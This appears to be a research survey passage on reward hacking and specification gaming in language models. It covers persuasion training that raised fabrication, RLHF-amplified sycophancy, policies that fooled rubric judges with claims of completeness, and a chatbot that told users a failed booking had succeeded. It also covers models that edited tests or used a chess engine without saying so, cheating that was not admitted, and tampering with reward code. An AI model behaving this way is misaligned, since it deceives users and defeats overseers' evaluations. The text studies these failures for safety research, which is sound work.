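El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models with 8 billion parameters to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 characters, who chose between two messages, and the models learned from the winning messages. The abstract pairs gains in sales and votes with increases in harm from different training runs, so comparing figures from a single run is safer. After one run, the Qwen model's social media posts beat those of its untrained version in 57.5% of contests,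 and the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%.

The Llama model's posts also won more often after the same training, but their disinformation rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Harmful content rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons that El and Zou report, but this exception shows that a model can sometimes win an audience without more falsehoods. El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people, who chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). Misrepresentation in those pitches had risen only from 2.28% to 2.60%, so most of their appeal probably came from something other than false claims.

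Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) report a stronger effect in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They turned 1,221 historical trials at London's Old Bailey into a game in which one model acts as prosecutor and another as juror. The prosecutor gets a fixed list of evidence and three turns to speak. Its reward is the increase in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for using the right format. Because the evidence is fixed, a judge model can count the claims that have no basis in it.

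For the smaller of the two main prosecutor models, 100 training steps raised the average shift in a stubborn juror's belief from 0.49 to 0.86. The juror started at a probability of 0.1, so the largest possible shift was 0.9. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also fabricated more when they later played an estate agent and a nutritionist, roles they had not been trained for.

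Fabrication and honest methods such as logical argument were both associated with larger shifts in belief, and the reward did not distinguish between them. The models may not have been lying in the ordinary sense, because when Wei and colleagues asked them whether their fabricated claims were true, models from later in training were worse at recognising the fabrications. The main limitation is that the juror was a language model, not a person. The same model, in a separate role, also counted the fabrications.

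### Noise and systematic error

Raters often disagree, and collecting more ratings averages out their random errors but not a bias they share. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an ideal case with no sampling noise, in which the reward model is fitted to the exact rate at which raters prefer each answer to each other answer. If raters lean towards answers that endorse a user's false belief, the reward model learns this preference perfectly, and training amplifies it.

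A small lean is enough. Suppose that a policy endorses a user's false belief 10% of the time, and that raters prefer an endorsing answer to a correcting one in 60% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, endorsing answers then score $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.405$ higher. If the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1, the ideal result of RLHF multiplies the odds of endorsement by $e^{0.405/0.1}$, or about 58:

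$$\text{new odds} = \frac{0.1}{0.9} \times 58 \approx 6.4$$

The policy now endorses the false belief about 86% of the time. If raters instead prefer the correcting answer in 60% of comparisons, endorsement falls from 10% to about 0.2% by the same calculation. Training then does what the developer wants, even though 40% of the individual verdicts are wrong. Which answer the majority prefers matters much more than how often a single rater errs.

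Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, increasing $n$ in best-of-n made the model more sycophantic, while on the others it made the model less so. Because the scores came from reward models, part of this preference for agreement may come from the models' own errors rather than from raters.

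Experiments with people support the same conclusion. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants. In the first, people imagined themselves in a dispute where online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, and read an AI system's response. In the second, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. In both, participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality than responses that did not simply take their side. The sycophantic responses also made participants more certain that they were right, and reduced their willingness to repair the relationship by 28% in the first experiment and 10% in the second.

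Whether this preference counts as an error depends on the true objective. The case for calling it an error is strongest for the imagined disputes, where outside readers had agreed on who was at fault. For the real conflicts, the researchers had only the participant's side of the story.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because that person may believe the mistake in the prompt. Thumbs-up buttons and Chatbot Arena collect ratings this way. Nobody has yet tested the conjecture, but if it is right, using independent raters would help.

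Averaging can also hide a systematic error that only a few people make. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice, so an average over all users would have looked fine. The researchers had made these users fairly easy to spot by adding background details that implied they were gullible or dependent.

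### Whether careful or assisted raters are enough

Some of these failures happened because raters lacked time, training or information, and a developer can supply all three. Stiennon and colleagues did so after an earlier project in which raters liked summaries that the researchers considered poor. They gave raters detailed instructions and regular feedback, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The raters then agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. But the training data took thousands of hours of rating, and a short summary of a Reddit post is easier to judge than most work for which developers would like to use human feedback.

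Wen's experiment also gives some support to careful rating. The answer key for the passages came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people can judge these questions well under good conditions. But the reward model trained on verdicts about arguments had also learned from people with no time limit, and optimising for it raised the share of wrong answers that raters accepted by 24 points, about as much as with Chatbot Arena. Careful rating may still help, because the reward model may have copied the careful verdicts badly, and the final raters had only three minutes.

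In both Leike's work on critiques and the sandwiching experiments, AI assistance helped people find mistakes. The models in those experiments had not been trained against the assisted raters, so the results can't show whether assistance would still work after a policy had learned, over thousands of training steps, which errors those raters miss. Wen and colleagues add that most studies of assistance have not tested it on subtle, misleading errors.

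In other cases, careful rating can help only if the rater also gets more information. Williams and colleagues trained one chatbot to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the tool and gave poor ratings when the chatbot reported an error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. Showing raters the tool's output would expose the lie, just as the white lines exposed the robot hand. More information would not prevent flattery, because Cheng's participants could read the sycophantic responses in full and still rated them higher.

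## Tasks scored by rubrics and language-model judges

Rubrics are meant to make ratings depend less on the general impression an answer gives. The rater decides whether the answer meets each criterion on a list for that question. A language model can do this for every answer in a training run, so developers now use rubrics to extend reinforcement learning to medicine, science and writing, where no program can check the answers.

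### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the method for medical and scientific questions. Each question has its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, and each criterion has a weight. A judge model answers yes or no for each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

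Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge decides that answer $y$ to question $x$ meets the criterion and 0 if not. Comparing an answer with a known solution is a special case with one criterion.

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) prints three criteria from a rubric for the question of how temperature affects the pH of water. The table applies them to two invented answers. Answer A is correct but doesn't mention heat. Answer B covers everything but wrongly concludes that hot water is acidic. Heating pure water lowers its pH but leaves it neutral.

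| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that pure water's pH depends on how warm it is and need not be 7 | 10 | yes | yes |
| Mentions that water absorbs heat when it splits into ions | 9 | no | yes |
| Notes that a pH value should come with the temperature of the measurement | 4 | yes | yes |
| Reward | | 14/23 = 0.61 | 23/23 = 1.00 |

The false claim doesn't lower Answer B's score because no criterion covers it. A rubric can also list faults, with negative weights. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), an answer that avoids a fault earns points equal to the size of that fault's weight. If calling hot water acidic had a weight of −10, the maximum score would be 33 points, and Answer A would win by 0.73 to 0.70. With any penalty below 9, Answer B would still win.

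Yes-or-no criteria suit facts better than style. For open-ended writing, the judge in *Writer-R1* (2026) scores each dimension on a scale. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a model uses an expert evaluator's scores for short stories to write a rubric that helps a weaker grader reproduce them.

Gunjal and colleagues report that training on rubrics raised scores on HealthBench, which uses physician-written rubrics, by up to 31% relative to training on a judge's single mark out of ten. The same small model, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the training rewards and graded the test, so the gain could reflect better answers, better exploitation of that judge, or both. The gain on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with an answer key, was smaller, at up to 7%, but is more reliable evidence.

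They also had judges choose between an answer that practitioners had approved and an altered copy of it. Judges of every size picked the approved answer more often when they had the rubric, and small judges improved most. But the altered copies were edits of ordinary answers, not the output of a policy trained against the judge.

### Measuring judge error

A rubric score can be too high because the judge credits criteria that the answer does not meet, or because the rubric leaves out something that matters, as with Answer B. In the second case, even a perfect judge would overrate the answer. Mahmoud and colleagues measured these two failures separately. They used unmodified rubrics from RubricHub, a large public collection, whereas in CHERRL, Wang and colleagues planted a flaw.

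To study judge error, they trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter policy on about 12,500 medical questions and another on about 19,800 science questions. They ran each training once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept everything else the same. The reference standard was a panel of three frontier models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which never supplied a reward. The panel graded the same answers with the same rubrics, so any gap between its score and the training score came from differences in judging. On answers generated before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

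Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{N}_t} w_c\, J_c}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{N}_t} w_c}$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_t$ is the set of criteria with new credit at step $t$, $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$, and $J_c$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects the credit and 0 otherwise. If a judge newly credits all three pH criteria and the panel rejects only the one about heat, the rate is 9/23, or 39%.

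| Subject | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | stayed at 15–21% |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | stayed at 19–28% |

The change in the exploitation rate is more informative than its level, because a judge that errs at random will wrongly credit some criteria for the first time in every interval, keeping the rate above zero even if the policy has learned nothing. The rate can also rise because real improvements become rarer while errors continue as before. The reward curves suggest that these effects don't fully explain the rise with the weak judge, because its scores kept rising steeply after the panel's had levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score went from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450, so the panel still rated the policy much better than before training. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters earned higher panel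 scores, but their exploitation rates rose by about as much.

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the judges with medical and science experts on answers written by older models. They used macro-F1, scored out of 100, which gives equal weight to the criteria that the experts passed and those they failed. The panel members scored 79 to 81, the strong judge 80, and the weak judge 76 in medicine and 75 in science. So the weak judge was only a few points worse on ordinary answers but allowed far more exploitation under training. Since the strong judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, some of the new credit that it gave during training and the panel rejected may have been deserved.

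HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, provided an outside check. *Health-SCORE* (2026) cites the benchmark's validation, in which this judge matched or exceeded physicians' average agreement on five of seven themes. The medical policy trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to a peak of 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues say it lost a quarter of its gain, but by the scores they list, it lost about a fifth. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% at step 350 and stayed near that level.

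They sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, with the help of a language model, into three kinds of error:

- *Partial satisfaction* (36.0%): the criterion has several parts and the answer meets only some of them, for instance by naming two symptoms instead of three.
- *Implicit content* (34.6%): the answer never makes the required point, but the judge infers it. An answer that says hot water contains more ions might get credit for saying that splitting into ions absorbs heat.
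- *Imprecise matching* (29.4%): the judge accepts a related idea, or the right general topic, in place of the specific claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy wrote more and more answers of a kind that both judges already tended to overrate, and does not seem to have discovered a new way to exploit them.

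### Credit for claiming to be correct

In one experiment in *OPD Before RL*, the policy did learn a trick. Wang and colleagues first trained the policy to imitate the answers of a larger model, which had seen each rubric and been instructed to score as highly as possible on it. They then applied reinforcement learning on science questions, with a 32-billion-parameter judge.

The policy increasingly wrote that its answers were correct and complete instead of making them so. When asked for a derivation in statistical physics, it wrote that its answer presented the full derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. The judge gave this answer full marks. Another policy, which had different initial training, gave an answer that contained actual formulas and scored 0.648.

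By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of answers for claims of this kind. Wang and colleagues had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to quote supporting text and give no credit for claims alone. The average score over all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Part of the fall may reflect stricter grading in general, since they did not regrade the unflagged answers. Still, the original judge had clearly stopped distinguishing good answers from bad. For 41.2% of questions, all eight sampled answers received full marks, so the rubric reward provided no training signal on those questions.

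The larger model's instruction to maximise the score may have encouraged such claims, so the researchers tried a run without it. The policy then learned to write outlines. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote instructions to "discuss the performance implications" and "provide a quantitative example" but did neither, and the judge gave it 30 points out of 30. By step 896, a search for outlines flagged 42.6% of answers, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The researchers had instructed the judge to give only yes-or-no decisions, without explanations, which may have made it easier to fool.

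### Judges that look accurate but choose badly

Before using a judge in training, developers usually check how well its scores correlate with trusted scores across many prompts. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) found that a judge can do reasonably well on this test and still be poor at picking the best answer to a given prompt. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a 0–100 scale. Across all answers, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. But most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, because some prompts get poor answers from every model.

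Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and the judge scored two answers equally in about 67% of comparisons. Picking the judge's favourite of the four answers achieved 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one. Suppose four answers have true scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same mark, the choice is random and the chosen answer's true score averages 0.74, even if that mark correctly reflects an easy prompt.

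This matters for training as well, because the reinforcement learning algorithm in most of these rubric experiments also compares answers to the same prompt. But Landesberg did not test training, and the result shows wasted effort rather than harm. GPT-5 recovered much of the lost information when it compared two answers directly instead of scoring each one. Ties fell from 60% to 4%, and it captured 61% of the possible improvement, up from 21%.

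### When the rubric leaves things out

A better judge does not help with a fault that no criterion mentions. To look for such faults, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the answers of the medical policy trained with the strong judge to those of the untrained model on 500 questions. The three panel models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they judged without it. Of the 432 questions on which both methods produced a clear winner, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it on 304, and the reverse happened on 8.

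Without the rubric, the models also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% depended on the answer being correct or avoiding a fault. A rubric's author can't list every way in which an answer could mislead or ramble, even if they can list what a good answer should mention. During training, the share of the first kind of criterion that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800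 characters.

This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which a machine increases the attributes its proxy includes by reducing those the proxy omits. The evidence is only a correlation, though. Training a policy on rubrics that put more weight on faults would test the explanation directly, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not do this.

Judge quality still mattered. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by about 1 point with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and by 0.31 points with the strong one.

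### Which verdict is closer to the truth

The same three models gave both verdicts, so the difference comes from the criteria they applied rather than from how capable they were. The best reason to trust the verdict given without the rubric is that the policy was trained throughout to satisfy rubrics, not to obtain that verdict.

But judging without the rubric was not neutral either. The models were told to score an answer that listed many items and got several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. The scale for factual correctness was based on the number of errors, with the lowest mark for five or more, so an answer three times as long and equally reliable would get a lower mark. This probably affected the result, because when Mahmoud and colleagues extracted factual claims from the answers, they found that answers satisfying more content criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims,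 but hardly a higher proportion of them. More errors are worse for a patient who might act on any of the claims, even if the proportion is unchanged, but a doctor checking for a missed diagnosis may prefer the longer list.

The conflict was also much milder on HealthBench's questions. The judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model on 407 (57%) of the 718 questions with a clear winner, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. That can't be the whole explanation, because this was the same policy, trained on the same RubricHub rubrics. Its answers grew less on these questions, from about 2,100 characters to 3,400.

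Agreement among the three models adds little support to either verdict. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying a rubric made judge models agree more with one another when scoring summaries but did not bring their scores closer to expert ratings. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that different kinds of judge erred in the same direction relative to human raters, particularly when the correct score depended on knowledge that the raters had but the text did not contain.

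Human judgements give some support to comparing answers overall instead of scoring them with a rubric. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 51 lawyers assess answers to 30 legal tasks, which a model had written at three intended levels of quality. For each task, a lawyer either scored the answers with an expert's rubric or picked the better of two. Ranking the levels by the lawyers' choices gave an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for rubric scores. The two methods differed less on single pairs, where the answer intended to be better won 66.9% of direct choices and 54.2% of comparisons by rubric score.

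This result is harder to interpret because the better answers were usually longer. The researchers estimate that about 66% of the direct choices' advantage over chance was associated with length. In the medical experiment, however, the models without a rubric picked the shorter answers, so a bias toward long answers can't explain their choices.

The strongest evidence in favour of rubric training also comes from human evaluation. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write research plans, using rubrics that another model had extracted from published papers. Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared the model's plans from before and after training for 100 research goals, with three experts per goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of assessments.

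Goel and colleagues had penalised plans of more than 750 words, after early runs produced much longer ones. They had also used the policy from step 100, because at about step 120 a stronger model's scores began to diverge from those of the training judge, which kept rising. Even then, the experts found the trained model's plans less feasible, preferring them on that point only 36.4% of the time. Overall, the results show that rubric training can produce improvements that experts recognise, at least when length is limited and optimisation pressure is moderate. No experts assessed plans from later in training, so the study can't show whether their preference would have reversed.

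The medical answers probably did get worse overall, as judging without the rubric indicated, but the size of the decline is doubtful. Physicians could settle much of this by comparing answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. *CLR-voyance* (2026) used this design with four physicians to evaluate a clinical model. Some pairs should be equally long, to separate the effect of length from that of content. Other physicians should check the individual claims, since a reader comparing two fluent answers may miss false claims. If physicians still preferred the trained model's answers after learning which claims were false, the rubric would have been the better guide.

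## How these experiments relate to specification gaming

Specification gaming is behaviour that meets an objective as written but not the outcome its designer wanted. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) described it this way in *Specification gaming* and had collected about 60 examples. A medical answer that meets most of its rubric but misleads its reader resembles this older kind of failure. If overoptimisation on tasks without an exact reward is the same failure, measurements of one are evidence about the other. Otherwise, a developer could close every loophole in a set of coding tests and learn little about why a model writes poor summaries.

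### The boat race and reward tampering

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known example of specification gaming. Researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. They assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

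Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the red block upside down instead. They attribute such behaviour to the reward, not the learning algorithm, and add that a better algorithm is more likely to find such solutions. Someone who only wants to test the algorithm might count the upside-down block as a success.

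Both agents found an unexpected way to score well on the measure without changing it. Changing the measure itself is called *reward tampering*. Krakovna and colleagues point out that every specification exists physically, as code on a computer or preferences in somebody's head, so an agent that acts in the real world may be able to alter it. They imagine a system that directs traffic and learns from its users' satisfaction. It could raise satisfaction by giving good directions or by nudging people towards destinations that are easier to reach, and the researchers see no clear line between the two.

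Studies of specification gaming, like studies of overoptimisation, need a reference standard. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) gave each small test environment a performance function that the agent could not see. An agent that earned a high reward but scored poorly on this function had done something its designers did not intend.

### Whether overoptimisation is a special case

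Gao and colleagues write that overoptimisation of a reward model can be viewed as a special case of specification gaming. This follows if a reward model counts as a specification, and Krakovna and colleagues use the word that broadly. One of their examples is the robot hand that blocked the camera's view, where the specification was a reward model trained on raters' choices.

Overoptimisation is still distinct from gaming, because it is a pattern in two curves and gaming is a kind of behaviour. Either can occur without the other. Egashira's policy exploited the word "Certainly", but its accuracy levelled off instead of falling. In the example from Kwa and colleagues, strict selection does harm by picking mediocre answers, which few people would call exploiting a loophole.

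So the two overlap, but neither fully contains the other. Depending on how they differ, a finding about one may not apply to the other.

Much of the apparent contrast between sudden gaming and gradual overoptimisation comes from averaging. The boat either circles in the lagoon or races, whereas Gao's reference scores change smoothly. A curve averaged over a thousand prompts can be smooth even if the response to each one changes abruptly, as it did in the riddle where best-of-n replaced a sponge with a tornado. Averages on fuzzy tasks can also jump, as they did when training led the policy in *Debate as Reward* to the blank template. Gao and colleagues suggest that policies able to manipulate a proxy may bring phase changes that break the trends they measured.

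A more useful difference is whether anyone can write down the intent. For the boat race, it is "Finish the race as fast as you can". Krakovna and colleagues point out that the reward for the Lego task left out the requirements that the red block be the right way up and aligned with the blue one. A designer can add these requirements once the agent's behaviour shows they are missing. No one can list everything that makes a summary good, so a developer who finds padded summaries can penalise length but can't complete the specification.

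Neither failure requires the system to know what its designers want. The boat probably had no notion of a race, and best-of-n can overoptimise without changing the policy at all. But *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes recent language models that exploited bugs in METR's scoring code. The models showed that they knew users would not want this, and they disavowed such strategies when asked. Being able to state the intent doesn't prove that a model had it in mind when it cheated, but it rules out the explanation that the model was incapable of understanding the task.

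Observers can usually recognise the boat's behaviour within a minute, but it is much harder to tell whether a medical answer got worse. The same three frontier models gave opposite verdicts on this with and without a rubric. Cheating can also be hard to detect in checkable tasks. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that researchers usually detect reward hacking by inspection or with judge models, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni therefore places exploits in coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses them, much as CHERRL plants a known flaw in a judge. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

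Of these differences, only the first designer's ability to write down the intent separates typical gaming from typical overoptimisation with any consistency. That ability affects how easily a developer can repair the proxy more than it affects how the failure arises.

### Four hard cases

The table applies the same comparisons to behaviour that people classify differently.

| Behaviour | How it appears | Can a stated rule settle it? | Does the model know better? | Can an observer tell? |
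|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded answers | Usually gradually | Rarely | No good evidence | Length is obvious, excess is not |
| Flattery | Usually gradually | Only in part | Unclear | Often not, especially the person flattered |
| Edited unit tests | Often abruptly | Usually | Often | Yes, if someone reads the changes |
| Use of a chess engine | In every run of one test | Yes, once the tester defined the terms | Disputed | Yes, from the record of the run |

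Padding is closest to plain overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments their optimised policies wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. Extremal Goodhart can explain this without assuming that the policies understood what readers wanted.

Flattery is harder to classify. A developer can tell a model not to flatter people but can't say exactly where sympathy ends and flattery begins. Users are also poor judges of whether they are being flattered, as the withdrawn GPT-4o update showed. A model that gets a higher rating by flattering a user has exploited the measure. But if weeks of flattery change what the user wants from a chatbot, this begins to look like reward tampering, because the user's preferences are the specification.

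Editing a unit test is the clearest case of tampering, because it defeats the test's purpose of checking that the code works. Wang and colleagues nevertheless place all these behaviours on one scale. It starts with surface features such as padding and flattery, then rises to shortcuts such as invented reasoning, then to manipulation of the judge, and finally to changes to the environment such as rewriting tests. They argue that policies move up this scale as capability and optimisation pressure increase.

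The scale is useful for sorting exploits by what they act on. It is less convincing as a sequence that models progress through, since most of the models in the Countdown-Code experiment did not learn to edit their tests through reinforcement learning alone. The exploits available to a model, and how often it happens to try them, may matter more than its position on the scale.

### When the intent itself is unclear

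The chess case shows how much can depend on two or three words. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an earlier test on Astra, an OpenAI model. According to the prompt, the test would evaluate "your ability to play chess" against a strong program, and only a win would score. The model could reach a chess engine from its working environment. Astra used the engine in all 20 runs and never disclosed this in its final output. It won 19 games and drew one.

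Hoang then linked the phrase "your own ability" to a definition, "the capacity to perform a task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning". The definition did not forbid engines. In five runs, Astra read it, did not use the engine and lost every game. Hoang then tried 41 prompt variants and retested the five most promising in ten runs each. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" reduced engine use to one run in ten. Three linked definitions that mentioned reasoning reduced it to none. With "your own knowledge", Astra still used the engine in three runs in ten.

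Five runs are too few to show that the full definition always works. A model that used the engine in 20% of runs would still avoid it in all five about a third of the time. But the fall from 20 out of 20 to 0 out of 5 is far too large to explain by chance.

Hoang concludes that testers should distinguish between failing to infer an unstated rule and knowingly breaking one. OpenAI trained Astra to use tools, so it could plausibly have counted them as part of its ability. The losses support this reading, since Astra gave up the score once the prompt made the intent clear. But the definition may instead have changed what Astra expected the tester to look for. A model that already understood the intent, and cheated only when it expected no objection, might behave the same way. Astra's silence about the engine fits either explanation, because a model that saw nothing wrong with using it may have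 seen no reason to mention it.

A reader of Hoang's post objected that a system that needs such exact wording is dangerous anyway. Hoang could try different phrases and see which worked, but somebody who gives an AI system a real task needs to know beforehand that it will do what they mean. The objection is right about safety, but Hoang may still be right about blame, since an employee who misreads an ambiguous instruction is not dishonest, even if they do as much damage as someone who is.

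The US standards agency NIST (2025) argues that a test's validity depends on whether the solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model intended. By this criterion, the original chess test was not a valid measure of Astra's own play, because its results depended on the engine.

This works only if the evaluator has a definite intent. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with the upside-down Lego block at one end and Move 37 at the other. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, made that move in its match against Lee Sedol, where it surprised human experts and proved pivotal in the game. Krakovna and colleagues say that nobody has an objective way to separate specification gaming from welcome surprises. Most people would still agree on how to classify the Lego block and Move 37.

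Specification gaming means meeting a specification while defeating its intent. It is hard to define on tasks without an exact reward, because the developer may not have decided what they intended. For example, a doctor checking for a missed diagnosis might welcome a long list of possibilities that a patient would find misleading. If the developer never decided whether the answer was for the doctor or the patient, there is no fact about whether the list is gaming. An experimenter can still measure what each group of readers thinks of the answers, but has to choose one group's judgement as the true objective before calling anything gaming.

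Ambiguity can't explain every case. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares several versions of one prompt. The original led to reward hacking in 80% of attempts. The rate was also 80% for the version with "Please do not cheat", and 95% for the one that asked for methods the designer probably intended. A defender of Hoang's reading could reply that "cheat" is as undefined as "ability".

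That reply is weaker against the results of *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), which tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The strictest prompt listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, so clearer rules helped a great deal. But eight models still passed tasks by cheating under that prompt, and four cheated more after receiving anti-cheating instructions.

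These results also show that a language model often has two specifications, the instructions in its prompt and the score that a program computes. The CoastRunners agent had only a score. A model that breaks an explicit rule to pass satisfies the score but violates even the letter of the instructions. Many researchers still call this specification gaming.

### From fuzzy tasks to specification gaming

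The experiments on reward models, raters and rubrics might nevertheless be evidence about gaming in general. The argument runs as follows:

1. Specification gaming happens when optimisation finds behaviour that a proxy overrates.
2. Overoptimisation on fuzzy tasks happens in the same way.
3. The process depends on how the proxy errs and how often the policy runs into those errors, not on whether a program, a model or a person computes the score.
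4. So experiments on fuzzy tasks are evidence about specification gaming.

The first premise describes the boat well, since the agent played the game many times and training strengthened whatever behaviour scored points. It describes the chess runs badly, because Hoang did not train Astra on the test. Astra read a description of the scoring and used the engine in its first games, so this behaviour came from earlier training or from its reasoning about the task. An experiment that trains a policy against one judge for hundreds of steps does not show how a model will behave when it first encounters a new scorer.

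The second premise is mostly right, but selection can also lower quality without anything that resembles an exploit, as it did with the middling answers. Skalse and colleagues proved that a simplified reward almost always conflicts with the true one under some change of policy. Their theorem, at least, applies whether the reward comes from a program or a person.

Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Egashira studied flaws in an exact checker, CHERRL studied flaws in a judge of open-ended writing, and their results on which features spread were partly similar. This similarity supports the premise, although CHERRL's evidence was weak.

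EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports many attempts to train models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to exploit coding tasks with reinforcement learning. The models learned exploits very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers prompted them to look for exploits. This is good evidence against the view that optimisation pressure always finds a flaw, but not against the premise, because the same pattern appears when a judge scores written answers. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the policy also failed to exploit its judge when the researchers had not planted examples. In both settings, the policy had to try an exploit before training could reward it, and EleutherAI's prompts presumably made such attempts more common.

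The premise covers the kind of process but not its speed or severity. A single way of disabling a test may work on every coding problem and get full marks each time, while a confident tone may persuade a rater only slightly more often than a cautious one. Gao's coefficients therefore don't show how soon a coding agent will start to edit its tests.

The argument holds for gaming that a model learns while training on the flawed score itself. Extending it to gaming on a new task also requires evidence that learning to exploit one kind of scorer makes a model more likely to exploit others.

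### Whether the behaviour carries over

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) was an early test of whether gaming transfers from an uncheckable task to a checkable one. The researchers trained models on a series of tasks that they could game, beginning with flattery about politics, then gave them access to the code that computed their own reward. The models sometimes changed that code, in well under 1% of trials, although no earlier task had involved changing it. This showed that transfer was possible, but not that flattery alone leads to tampering, because the series also included intermediate tasks that resembled tampering more closely.

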